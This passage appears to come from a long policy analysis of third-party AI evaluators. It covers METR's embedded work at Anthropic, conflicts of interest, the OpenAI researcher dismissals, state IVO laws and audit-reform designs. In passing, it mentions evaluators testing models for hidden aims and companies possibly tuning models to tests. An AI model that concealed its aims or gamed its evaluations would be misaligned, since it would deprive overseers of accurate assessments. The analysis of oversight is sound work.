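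Accenture's position is more conventional, because Anthropic pays it. The two companies also do a lot of other business together. In December 2025 they announced plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noticed that Anthropic said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

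Anthropic could influence its evaluators at Accenture even if it were a small client for the company as a whole. Accenture's revenue is around $70 billion a year. If Anthropic spent $1 billion over five years entirely on Accenture's fees, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Accenture's revenue. But the evaluations belong to Faculty, a specialist AI business much smaller than its parent, and the same $200 million could matter a great deal to the people running it. Enron was similarly a small client for Arthur Andersen as a whole, but a large one for the partner in charge.

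### Who can withdraw access, and who decides what readers see?

Gyges's bluntest objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisors, Anthropic could dismiss METR's staff. The staff know this, and they know that no other organization could give them the same access to Claude.

METR has some power of its own. Amodei said publicly that he would let evaluators in and named METR as an example, so ending its access after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic and give lawmakers an argument for compulsory inspections. This threat is less likely to stop a company from answering questions more slowly after criticism or inviting a different evaluator next time, because outsiders would probably never notice.

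Control of publication has changed more than control of access. METR could tell outsiders nothing about its 2023 pilots without permission. In 2026 it published several reports under different terms:

| METR's work | What the company controlled | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February risk report | Publication, through a veto it did not use | Anthropic had redacted nothing |
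| Frontier Risk Report on four companies | Release of non-public evidence | Nothing important was missing, except where noted |
| Review of Anthropic's August risk report | Redaction of non-public information | The review described every important redaction |
| Assessment of Anthropic's AI research in October | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic had redacted most of the most informative evidence |

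METR's Frontier Risk Report covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control over the report itself.

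Anthropic made a real concession in giving up its veto, because it can redact the evidence for a conclusion but can't suppress the conclusion itself. METR also secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It used that right in November, and its assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

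Readers of the November assessment were in a worse position than readers of the earlier reports, even though METR had seen more. Better access is part of the reason, because an evaluator who sees only ordinary documents learns little that a company needs to hide. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to avoid helping rivals. Under the Forum's letter, a company may protect its intellectual property, but only for a limited time. A redaction can both protect the public from a faster race and protect Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, and outsiders can't tell how much of each it does.

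Access to the private version of an Anthropic report did let METR correct an impression that the company's public statements had given. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", a criticism no outsider could have made from the public report.

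METR's capacity limits what it can do with its access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the Anthropic assessment for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They conducted around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, headcount, test scores and the use of AI. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges concludes that METR could not record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it.

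Gyges is right if the task is to supervise the whole company. A small team can still answer a narrower question, such as whether research has sped up, if it can request the right data. But it may not know what to request. A team of six has to rely on the company's employees to tell it where to look, and those employees need to feel free to do so.

### The OpenAI dismissals

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

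The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

People outside OpenAI can't settle this dispute, because the messages and the investigation aren't public. The accounts may be compatible, since a researcher could break a reasonable confidentiality rule while trying to tell an evaluator something it needed to know. Every AI company needs such rules, because a careless message could reveal a security weakness.

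Whoever is right, the episode could make METR's work harder. An OpenAI employee who wants to warn an evaluator now has a reason to ask a manager first or keep quiet. The Forum's letter addressed retaliation against evaluators, but employees who talk to them face a more immediate risk. An evaluator might keep its funding, its desk and its right to publish and still miss the most important fact because an employee who knew it was afraid to mention it.

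### Colleagues, spouses and future employers

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR works out of Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the disclosure understates the problem and argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside.

Gyges overstates this in one respect, since American rules on auditors' independence don't forbid ordinary friendships with a client's staff. But they are strict about close family. For example, an accountant whose spouse sits on a company's board can't help audit it.

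A case of this kind came up in September. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. METR published its findings on August 26, two weeks before news of the appointment. The timing matters because investigators can't recuse themselves over an appointment that hasn't been made. But the reply leaves open whether Christiano and OpenAI were already discussing the appointment during METR's investigation.

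Gyges points to another family connection. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He used to run the charity now called Coefficient Giving, which helped fund the organization METR grew out of, and METR thanked him in some of its early work. These ties don't give Karnofsky any control over METR, but some of METR's staff, if they criticized Anthropic, would be criticizing the employer of someone who helped their field get started.

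People also move between the evaluators and the companies. An Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. Korbak had earlier worked at the UK AI Security Institute, and Balesni at Apollo. Hires from a company bring knowledge that METR badly needs, but they may also keep old loyalties or shares in the company. An evaluator who hopes to work at a company has a more direct reason to please it.

The clearest example is an evaluator's job talks with Anthropic, which METR disclosed in November. METR has a demanding test for such cases. Staff must write down every detail of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Many probably would. American accountants who discuss a job with a company they are auditing must tell their firm and leave the audit until the matter is settled. METR's disclosure to readers is better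 than silence, but they cannot tell how far to discount the result.

Research on credit rating analysts suggests that the worry is reasonable but easy to exaggerate. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs. But Elisabeth Kempf found that analysts who later joined investment banks had been more accurate, on average, than colleagues who rated similar securities. An analyst who wants a good job has reason to look competent as well as friendly. Which motive is stronger may depend on whether the analyst is judging the prospective employer, as was the case at METR.

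Companies can also own part of an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire as part of a $50 million funding round led by Menlo Ventures, which is also a large investor in Anthropic. OpenAI might worry that Goodfire would treat it harshly or leak its information, while the public might worry that Goodfire would be lenient if it ever examined Anthropic. A minority stake doesn't normally give an investor control, and there is no evidence that Anthropic has tried to influence Goodfire's work. OpenAI's choice of Goodfire may suggest that it doesn't consider the stake important. The Forum's letter rules out evaluators that a frontier AI company owns, but leaves unclear how large a stake can be before it matters.

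### One view of the risks

Bak-Coleman thinks these individual ties matter less than the pattern they form. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help start evaluators, and staff move among all of them. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is on METR's board and used to be its chief operating officer. He was also a founding adviser to Transluce and co-founded the company that introduced the AIUC-1 standard. Page Hedley, who runs a Forum member called Guidelight, has worked for OpenAI, an academic center with effective altruist funding, and a charity in the same movement. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the evaluators of BP and Shell had similar ties to the oil industry.

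Defenders answer that the field has always been small. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluate models, and few others have worked with a model before its release. The Frontier Model Forum says that few outside organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that experts who know both AI and a field such as biosecurity are rare. This explains why the ties exist but doesn't make them harmless, and Kwak would expect cultural capture to be strongest in small communities.

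The charge that evaluators are tied to effective altruism is harder to assess, because it isn't obvious which way such ties would bias them. Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the top AI companies, while other critics think they exaggerate the danger of AI. An evaluator who fears a catastrophe has little reason to reassure the public about a dangerous model, but might be gentler with a company that shares that fear. Anthropic's founders have close ties to the movement and have always presented the company as the careful one, so an evaluator with the same outlook might be quicker to give the benefit of the doubt to Anthropic than to Meta.

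A shared outlook can also affect which questions evaluators ask. An evaluator who worries mainly about loss of control will use limited access to study that, and nobody may look at how a model treats a lonely teenager. Eric Syphard of the defense contractor Booz Allen told Curi that many evaluations concentrate on what models can do and neglect problems such as how often they introduce software vulnerabilities. The field does have some variety. Transluce has worked on mental health, and the signers of the Forum's letter include Joy Buolamwini, known for research on racial bias in face recognition, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent skeptic of claims about imminent catastrophe. But the letter is about the conditions for embedding evaluators, and their signatures don't mean that Anthropic or OpenAI will embed people like them.

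In 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that AI evaluation could become a monoculture. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field planted with a single crop. If three evaluators each have a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous ability and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8 percent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they use the same tests and assumptions and so make the same mistakes, that chance is 20 percent. A company could then truthfully say that three organizations had examined its model, though the public would be hardly safer than if only one had.

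None of this requires anyone to be dishonest or financially dependent on the company. It also makes the Forum's second condition, several evaluators with different expertise, more useful than it first appears. Anthropic's evaluators, METR, SecureBio and Accenture, partly meet that condition because SecureBio studies biology and Accenture comes from a different business culture, but Anthropic chose all three.

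### Has dependence distorted the findings?

The critics have documented many ways AI companies could influence evaluators, but they have not shown that any of these changed METR's conclusions. METR's published work is the best available evidence on that question, and some of it is unwelcome to the companies.

In its February risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used its model. METR reviewed the report and objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR concluded that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Other evidence, including METR's own tests, led it to accept the conclusion that the risk was very low.

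In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A timid evaluator would probably have left out the second point, and Anthropic would not have included it if it could dictate the text.

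In both reviews, METR criticized the reasoning or the warning signs but agreed that the risk was low. A suspicious reader could see this as a compromise that lets METR look tough without blocking an Anthropic release. A simpler explanation is that the risk was low. The reviews would look much the same under either explanation.

The November assessment of Anthropic's research is even harder to classify. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny reports that, on Anthropic's own index of model ability, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the difference might arise because the index understated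 the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

Such a wide range leaves a lot to judgment, and Moore and colleagues found that ambiguous evidence lets auditors' interests influence their conclusions. It is unclear which answer Anthropic would have preferred. A high figure made its August statement look too reassuring, but it also supported Amodei's September argument that AI was speeding up AI research and that companies must therefore slow down. Nor did a high figure hurt Anthropic's reputation for having good models. METR disclosed that most, but not all, of its staff who worked on the assessment shared the main judgment. A company's press office would have had little reason to include this sign of honest disagreement.

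These reports are good evidence that METR will criticize a company that gives it access, but weaker evidence that it criticizes as much as it should. Gujarat's auditors also reported some factories as over the limit, and their leniency could be measured only when engineers repeated the readings. Short and colleagues found that payment affected factory audits, but the effect was too small to see in a single report. An effect of that size on METR would be just as hard to see in one of its reports.

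Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop while outsiders have to rely on opaque judgment, and her point applies to evaluators as well as companies. A researcher who wanted to test METR's independence could compare its reports on companies that give it access with its reports on models anyone can download, or give the evidence METR used to people with no ties to the industry and see whether they reach the same conclusions. The second test would need the evidence that Anthropic redacted. When METR moved into Anthropic's offices, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests matter alongside access. No second team with the same access has yet published a repeat of METR's assessment.

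## Who decides by law which evaluators qualify?

Anthropic chose METR, SecureBio and Accenture without having to show any public authority that they were independent or competent. Governments are starting to take an interest in such choices, and between April and September 2026 four American states passed laws about AI evaluators. Three of the laws concern independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against stated criteria. The laws differ on who approves evaluators and whether any company must hire one.

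### California approves auditors but requires no audits

California's governor signed two laws on September 9. One of them, SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until the start of 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has staff with enough technical expertise and manages its conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result. The IVO must also have no "operational or management dependence" on the company. These conditions resemble AEF-1's, but a state agency will be able to suspend an IVO that breaks them.

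Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether those are good enough. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so some of its advisers on who may evaluate AI companies will work for those companies.

Companies don't have to hire an IVO, but one that does gets a modest advantage in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard is relevant evidence, but it doesn't settle the case. The bill's 2025 version offered a much larger advantage. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it would have given developers of certified systems an affirmative defense against certain claims, meaning they could have defeated such a claim even if they had caused the harm.

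Lawmakers also dropped a plan for official safety standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a version of the bill in which a seven-member state commission would have written two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance and one for best practice. Lawmakers removed the commission from the bill on August 24. California will therefore designate expert evaluators without writing its own standards for the systems they evaluate.

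The companion law, AB 1405, applies to a wider group of auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must be on a public register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines such an audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. If the register uses the same definition, METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was moving would probably not count as a covered audit.

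Registered auditors may not look for, negotiate or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. On an audit covered by this rule, the METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic would have had to end the talks or leave the team. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking such jobs for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company they had worked for in the previous 12 months. Lawmakers replaced those 12-month limits with a general ban on interests and relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence. This ban covers more situations but leaves more to the auditor's own judgment.

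California will let only registered people evaluate AI systems, but registering doesn't involve a test of skill. The official summary of AB 1405 mentions fees, disclosures and rules of conduct, but no exam. New York's 1896 law, by contrast, made accountants pass an exam to use a title but let anybody do accounting work. California exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of the rules on reporting and independence, presumably because the state's accountancy board already regulates them.

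### Connecticut asks evaluators to propose the standard

Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs under a program that runs from October 2027 to March 2031, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026). Companies can choose whether to seek verification from one. The program is part of a broad consumer protection bill.

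The Connecticut General Assembly's *HB 5222 Amendment* (2026) requires each applicant to name the harms it wants to prevent, propose an acceptable level of each risk, and explain how it will measure whether a model stays within that level. Applicants must also submit their staff's qualifications and their conflict-of-interest policies. The department can reject a weak proposal without first writing a standard.

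This lets the state try several methods at once, but companies could choose the most lenient IVO. Suppose one IVO verifies chatbots that give dangerous medical advice in no more than 1 in 10,000 conversations, and another accepts 1 in 1,000. A company whose chatbot gives such advice in 1 in 2,000 conversations fails the first test and passes the second. It can then truthfully advertise that a state-approved organization has verified its chatbot.

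A verified company may present the verification as evidence when a private person sues it for injury or property damage, but only if the case concerns a risk that the IVO checked. The verification does not help the company in cases brought by the attorney general or a state agency. The company also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

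Under one provision, the state may revoke an IVO's approval if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. Fire insurers similarly learned from what happened afterwards whether the products their laboratory had approved were safe. The provision could work for frequent harms, such as leaks of personal data. But the state must evaluate the program by the end of 2028, only fifteen months after it starts, and even a very bad verifier of rare disasters would probably look fine by then.

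Virginia's legislators considered going further. As introduced, HB 797 would have had a state technology agency license independent verification organizations, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The law that passed, printed in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), only ordered a study, due November 1, 2026. Legislators asked whether anyone has identifiable, measurable ways to determine an AI system's risk, and whether licensing would be feasible. These are sensible questions to ask before creating a license, but the state provided just $25,000 to answer them, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

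### Illinois requires the audit but approves nobody

Of the five state laws, only the one in Illinois requires companies to hire an outside auditor. SB 315, signed in July 2026, borrows much from earlier California and New York laws on frontier AI, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out that neither of those requires outside audits. The Illinois law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

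No agency licenses or designates these auditors. The rule requires them to be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, according to the summary in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). But the company makes the first judgment about who qualifies.

The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit and reports on whether the company substantially complied with the law, where it fell short and how good its internal controls are. The report must also name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. Signed opinions helped make accounting a profession, and Illinois has now given AI auditors something similar. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see the full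 report, while the public gets a summary.

The law mainly requires each company to write, publish and follow its own plan for managing catastrophic risks, so an auditor could sign off on a company that had faithfully followed a weak plan. According to the Assembly committee's account, auditors must also work to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". AI auditors have hardly any such standards for catastrophic risk, so they could end up just checking paperwork, as many of Europe's platform auditors did.

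MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* argues that the 2028 start date gives people about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. That is a reasonable amount of time to hire and train auditors, but it may be too short for them to agree on how much evidence is needed to show that a model is safe.

### Congress has drafts but no law

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license independent verification organizations (IVOs), set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and suspend those that broke the rules. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and show it unredacted records. Kalkar and colleagues add that the draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for willful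 misconduct, and would override some state laws. In July, the FRONTIER AI Act proposed assessments every six months by IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department.

The proposals have changed since then. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, describes three major bills that were before Congress as of December 4, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

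The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would resemble bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors much more than METR's six employees at Anthropic do, because a company couldn't end their access after an unfavorable report. They would also depend on the government in power for their budget and instructions.

### Europe scores evaluators, and Britain trains them

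The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice asks signatories to use qualified independent evaluators in many cases. The EU's AI Office, which enforces these duties, has to decide which evaluators qualify.

The European Commission's AI Office is working on a system that would score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the Commission, evaluators should know the subject they are testing, such as biology, and have the skills to test models for systemic risks. They should also be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. The AI Office presented its proposal to experts from 19 organizations in July 2026. Some of the experts asked for clearer scoring and criteria for financial and management independence. The office responded in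 a report on October 21, but the report describes only its current views, so the system is not final.

A score can give more information than a yes or no, for example that an evaluator is excellent at biology but gets much of its income from one developer. A single total would hide this, because an evaluator with 9 points out of 10 for skill and 3 for independence has the same total as one with 6 for each. The AI Office could avoid the problem by publishing the two scores separately or requiring a minimum for each.

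The code lets a company proceed without an outside evaluator if it searches early and still can't find an adequately qualified one. This exception makes the minimums hard to set. If the AI Office sets them too high, more companies could use the exception and there would be fewer outside evaluations, but if it sets them too low, a company could use a weak evaluator to help show that it had met its obligations.

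The UK government has started with individual practitioners. Its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in September 2025, promised £11 million for new assurance methods and a group of professional and standards bodies that would draft a voluntary code of ethics and describe the skills AI assurance requires. The group's work could later support certification or registration of practitioners. This order fits the advice of Groves and colleagues to settle the necessary skills before creating a profession, but a voluntary code gives British companies no new reason to buy an evaluation.

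| | Who approves evaluators | Independence | Competence | Must companies use one? | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | No dependence on the company, no pay tied to results | Technical staff and suitable methods | No | Relevant evidence in lawsuits |
| California AB 1405 | The same agency keeps a register | No job talks during an audit, no impairing interests | No exam | No | Nothing directly |
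| Connecticut HB 5222 | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five | Policies the applicant submits | Staff and methods the applicant describes | No | Evidence in some private lawsuits |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody in advance | Financial independence | "Competent" | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Compliance with the law |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Rules the Center would write | Rules the Center would write | Yes, twice a year | Compliance with the law |
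| EU scoring plan | AI Office | Freedom from the developer's influence | Subject knowledge and testing skill | Often, for companies that sign the code | Better evidence of compliance |

### Which should come first, the auditors or the audits?

Fathom, a nonprofit, sponsored SB 813, which in California means it brought the idea to a legislator and campaigned for it. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that AI evaluation is growing but still young, and falls short of the trust infrastructure that AI needs. Fathom takes no corporate donations, so it has no obvious financial interest in the answer. The Alliance for Secure AI, which also supported the bill, told the Assembly committee that no reliable standards existed for who is qualified to test advanced AI.

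Business groups had used a similar argument to oppose audits. In a letter against AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and complained that it had no comprehensive standards for audits or auditors' conduct. The Assembly committee listed several bills that had lost their audit requirements in the legislature, and concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could audit and how.

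SB 813 was an attempt to supply those rules. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, opposed the bill as premature, arguing that lawmakers should first decide which uses of AI need outside verification. Each objection is reasonable on its own, but lawmakers who accepted both could not require audits until they had approved auditors, or approve auditors until they had required audits.

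The history of accounting suggests that auditors can come before a legal mandate if customers already want their opinion. Licensed software engineers had no such customers. California's IVOs may or may not have them. Insurers or hospitals might start asking AI suppliers for an IVO's report, which would make the designation useful without a mandate. Otherwise, IVOs will depend on lawmakers to create their market. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

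Supporters also cite Fathom's own polling, in which 67 percent of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs. Most of them had probably never heard of an IVO before the pollster described one, so the result shows that people like the idea of independent experts. It is only weak evidence that they would trust a particular IVO, and it doesn't measure whether that trust would be deserved.

### What a government's approval can do

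A government that approves evaluators could hold them to a minimum standard of conduct. Officials can enforce a ban on fees tied to results, or on discussing jobs with the companies being evaluated, even if nobody agrees on how to test a model for hidden aims. Officials would find it harder to enforce a minimum standard of competence, because states could examine midwives on proven practices and AI evaluation has few of these.

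The Business Software Alliance worries that a state could favor particular methods before they are mature. SB 813 reduces this danger by leaving methods out of the statute and requiring the agency to revise its criteria regularly. But the agency can still make a method hard to abandon. If the first few IVOs all use the same benchmark, later applicants will find it safer to propose that benchmark than to explain a better one to officials who have never seen it.

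The association also complains that the law sets no minimum experience and doesn't require applicants to have accreditation or independently validated methods. These gaps matter because a state designation makes an organization more credible to customers and courts, whether or not its work is good. But adding these requirements would help existing firms. A new evaluator can't gain experience with unreleased models unless AI companies give it access, so if the law required such experience, the companies could partly decide who qualified, a pattern similar to the one Larson described. A fairer test might give every applicant the same models with known faults and count how many of the faults each one found.

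The approval can also become worth more than the evaluator's findings, as Partnoy argued had happened with credit ratings. California's law does this in a small way, since it makes it relevant that an audit "has been performed" but doesn't mention the result. A court would presumably also want to know what the auditor found, but a company's lawyers could emphasize that the audit took place. The Business Software Alliance expects some companies to buy audits defensively for this reason. Such a company wants a report that will look good in court, and may prefer an IVO that asks few difficult questions.

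The danger is limited in California and Connecticut because companies can do business without the approval. It would have been greater under the 2025 version of SB 813, which could have let a company use its certificate to defeat a lawsuit. The Great American AI Act would increase the danger in another way, by guaranteeing IVOs customers and shielding them from most lawsuits. A careless IVO would have little to fear except losing its license, and a government that had licensed only a few IVOs might hesitate to revoke a license.

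### Only catastrophes?

Kalkar and colleagues object that lawmakers are building this system around frontier companies and catastrophic risks. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Most harm from AI falls far below that threshold, including the harm from a hiring program that wrongly rejects thousands of qualified people.

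The researchers would rather have evaluators examine AI in the setting where people use it. The same model may draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the second use may need an independent check. An evaluator's finding would apply only to the use examined, and a new version of the model would need a new review. Several of the researchers work for organizations that evaluate AI, including Chowdhury's Humane Intelligence, and such a system could bring those organizations more business. That financial interest is a reason to check the charge against the laws, and the charge fits some laws better than others.

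Describing these laws as focused on catastrophic risk is accurate for Illinois and for the June and July proposals in Congress. But Connecticut's program covers personal injury, property damage and privacy, and Virginia's study covers injury and property damage. SB 813 covers the risks of any AI system or model and doesn't mention catastrophes. Kalkar and colleagues' own table lists a catastrophic focus for only three of the eight measures it compares.

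Those three are also the only measures in the table that would make companies pay for evaluations. So evaluators who need steady work will have more reason to learn how to judge a frontier company's plan for preventing a biological attack than how a hospital's scheduling software treats disabled patients. New York City's Local Law 144 shows that lawmakers can require audits for ordinary harms, but also that employers can easily avoid a requirement that depends on how they use a tool.

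There is a good argument for starting with catastrophes. A hospital that buys bad software can stop using it and sue the supplier, but nobody could undo an engineered epidemic. Illinois also needs to supervise only a handful of easily identified companies. If the law covered individual uses instead, a thousand employers using one model in a thousand different ways might each need an assessment, and there aren't nearly enough qualified evaluators for that. Kalkar and colleagues accept that many uses wouldn't need an IVO, and want lawmakers to choose which do by how severe the possible harm is, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the affected people are.

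## Which arrangements keep evaluators honest and trusted?

The new laws in California, Connecticut and Illinois let an AI company choose and pay its evaluator. Some reformers want to take that choice away from the company. Others would leave it in place but make lenient or careless work easier to discover. Most of these ideas have been tried in other fields.

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) collected much of that record in *Outsider Oversight*, when debate was mainly about audits of hiring software and face recognition. They compared 13 inspection systems, from organic farming to nursing homes. In six, the inspected company chose and paid a third-party auditor. All six required auditors to be accredited, but only two required companies to rotate them. Raji and colleagues warned that if the company also decides what the auditor examines and sees, the audit may be no better than the company's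 own test of itself.

### Who picks the evaluator, and who pays?

A common fund would stop companies from using fees to reward leniency. Kalkar and colleagues have described in detail how one could work for AI:

1. A law determines which uses of AI need an evaluation and makes companies pay in advance, with higher fees for more complex work.
2. A designation body decides which IVOs qualify, and for what. An IVO that can assess classroom tutors would not automatically be allowed to test for hacking ability.
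3. A separately governed administrator collects the fees. A public body approves its budget, and outside accountants check its books every year.
4. IVOs bid for an evaluation by submitting a plan that sets out their questions, methods and the evidence they need. A committee rejects inadequate plans before it compares prices.
5. The company can object that the chosen IVO has a conflict of interest or lacks a necessary skill, but it can't pick a replacement.
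6. The administrator pays the IVO as it completes agreed stages of the work. The IVO earns nothing extra for a favorable verdict or for finding more faults.
7. The designation body inspects a sample of finished evaluations, and poor work counts against an IVO the next time it bids.

The compulsory fee has precedents. For example, American drug companies have paid toward the government's review of their products since 1992. Voluntary funds are a weaker arrangement. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about deleted posts, but the board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust.

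Stopping a company from choosing its evaluator probably matters as much as stopping it from paying the evaluator. A company that still chose could reward a lenient evaluator by choosing it again, even if a fund paid the fees. Raji and colleagues cite research on car inspections, in which owners favored lenient inspectors and were less likely to return to stations that had failed their cars. The reform that made Gujarat's auditors more truthful stopped companies from both choosing and paying their auditors.

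The main drawback of the design is that evaluators would depend on the administrator instead. An IVO that annoys one client today can look for another, but one that annoyed the administrator might lose all its work. The committee would also have little choice if only one or two organizations could do a particular test. Companies would have to show unreleased models to people they hadn't picked, so Kalkar and colleagues want security checks on IVOs and controlled rooms for sensitive material. They acknowledge that most of the necessary institutions don't exist yet.

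Their plan also borrows from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks and other financial firms. When the authority is worried about a firm, it can order a review by an independent expert, called a "skilled person". Either the authority or the firm appoints the expert, and the firm pays either way. This gives the regulator expertise it may lack without charging taxpayers, though an expert the firm appoints may still want to please the firm.

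In the AI version, a panel of one or more IVOs that had no part in the original evaluation would examine a disputed finding or carry out an extra assessment. They would be paid from a protected reserve in the fund. Such a panel could, for example, have reviewed METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

### Repeating a sample of the work

Repeat checks make false reports more likely to be caught. Suppose a second team repeats a fifth of all evaluations in the earlier model, where the auditor's client is worth 9 million. If the team recognizes every false report it checks, the chance of detection is 20 percent, and a penalty above 45 million keeps the auditor honest. If it recognizes only half of them, the chance falls to 10 percent and the penalty must exceed 90 million. Repeat checks are therefore most useful for results that a second team can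 clearly confirm or refute, such as a test score, and less useful for a judgment that a model has no hidden aims.

Evaluators also shouldn't know in advance which of their work inspectors will check. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* found that accounting firms' own inspections were often predictable, and that teams concentrated their effort on the audits that inspectors later selected. After a good rating, their effort returned to its earlier level. Hospitals may behave similarly. A study of 205 hospitals in England, cited by Raji and colleagues, found that patients noticed cleaner wards during inspection periods.

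Kalkar and colleagues propose checking some evaluations chosen at random, along with high-stakes ones and those that drew credible complaints. The AI company would have to keep the test records and the exact version of the model tested, and a second group of outsiders would see the company's secrets.

### A public board that inspects the auditors

An inspection board checks for bad work across a whole trade. Brundage and colleagues based their proposed "auditor of auditors" on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Before the PCAOB existed, American accounting firms reviewed each other.

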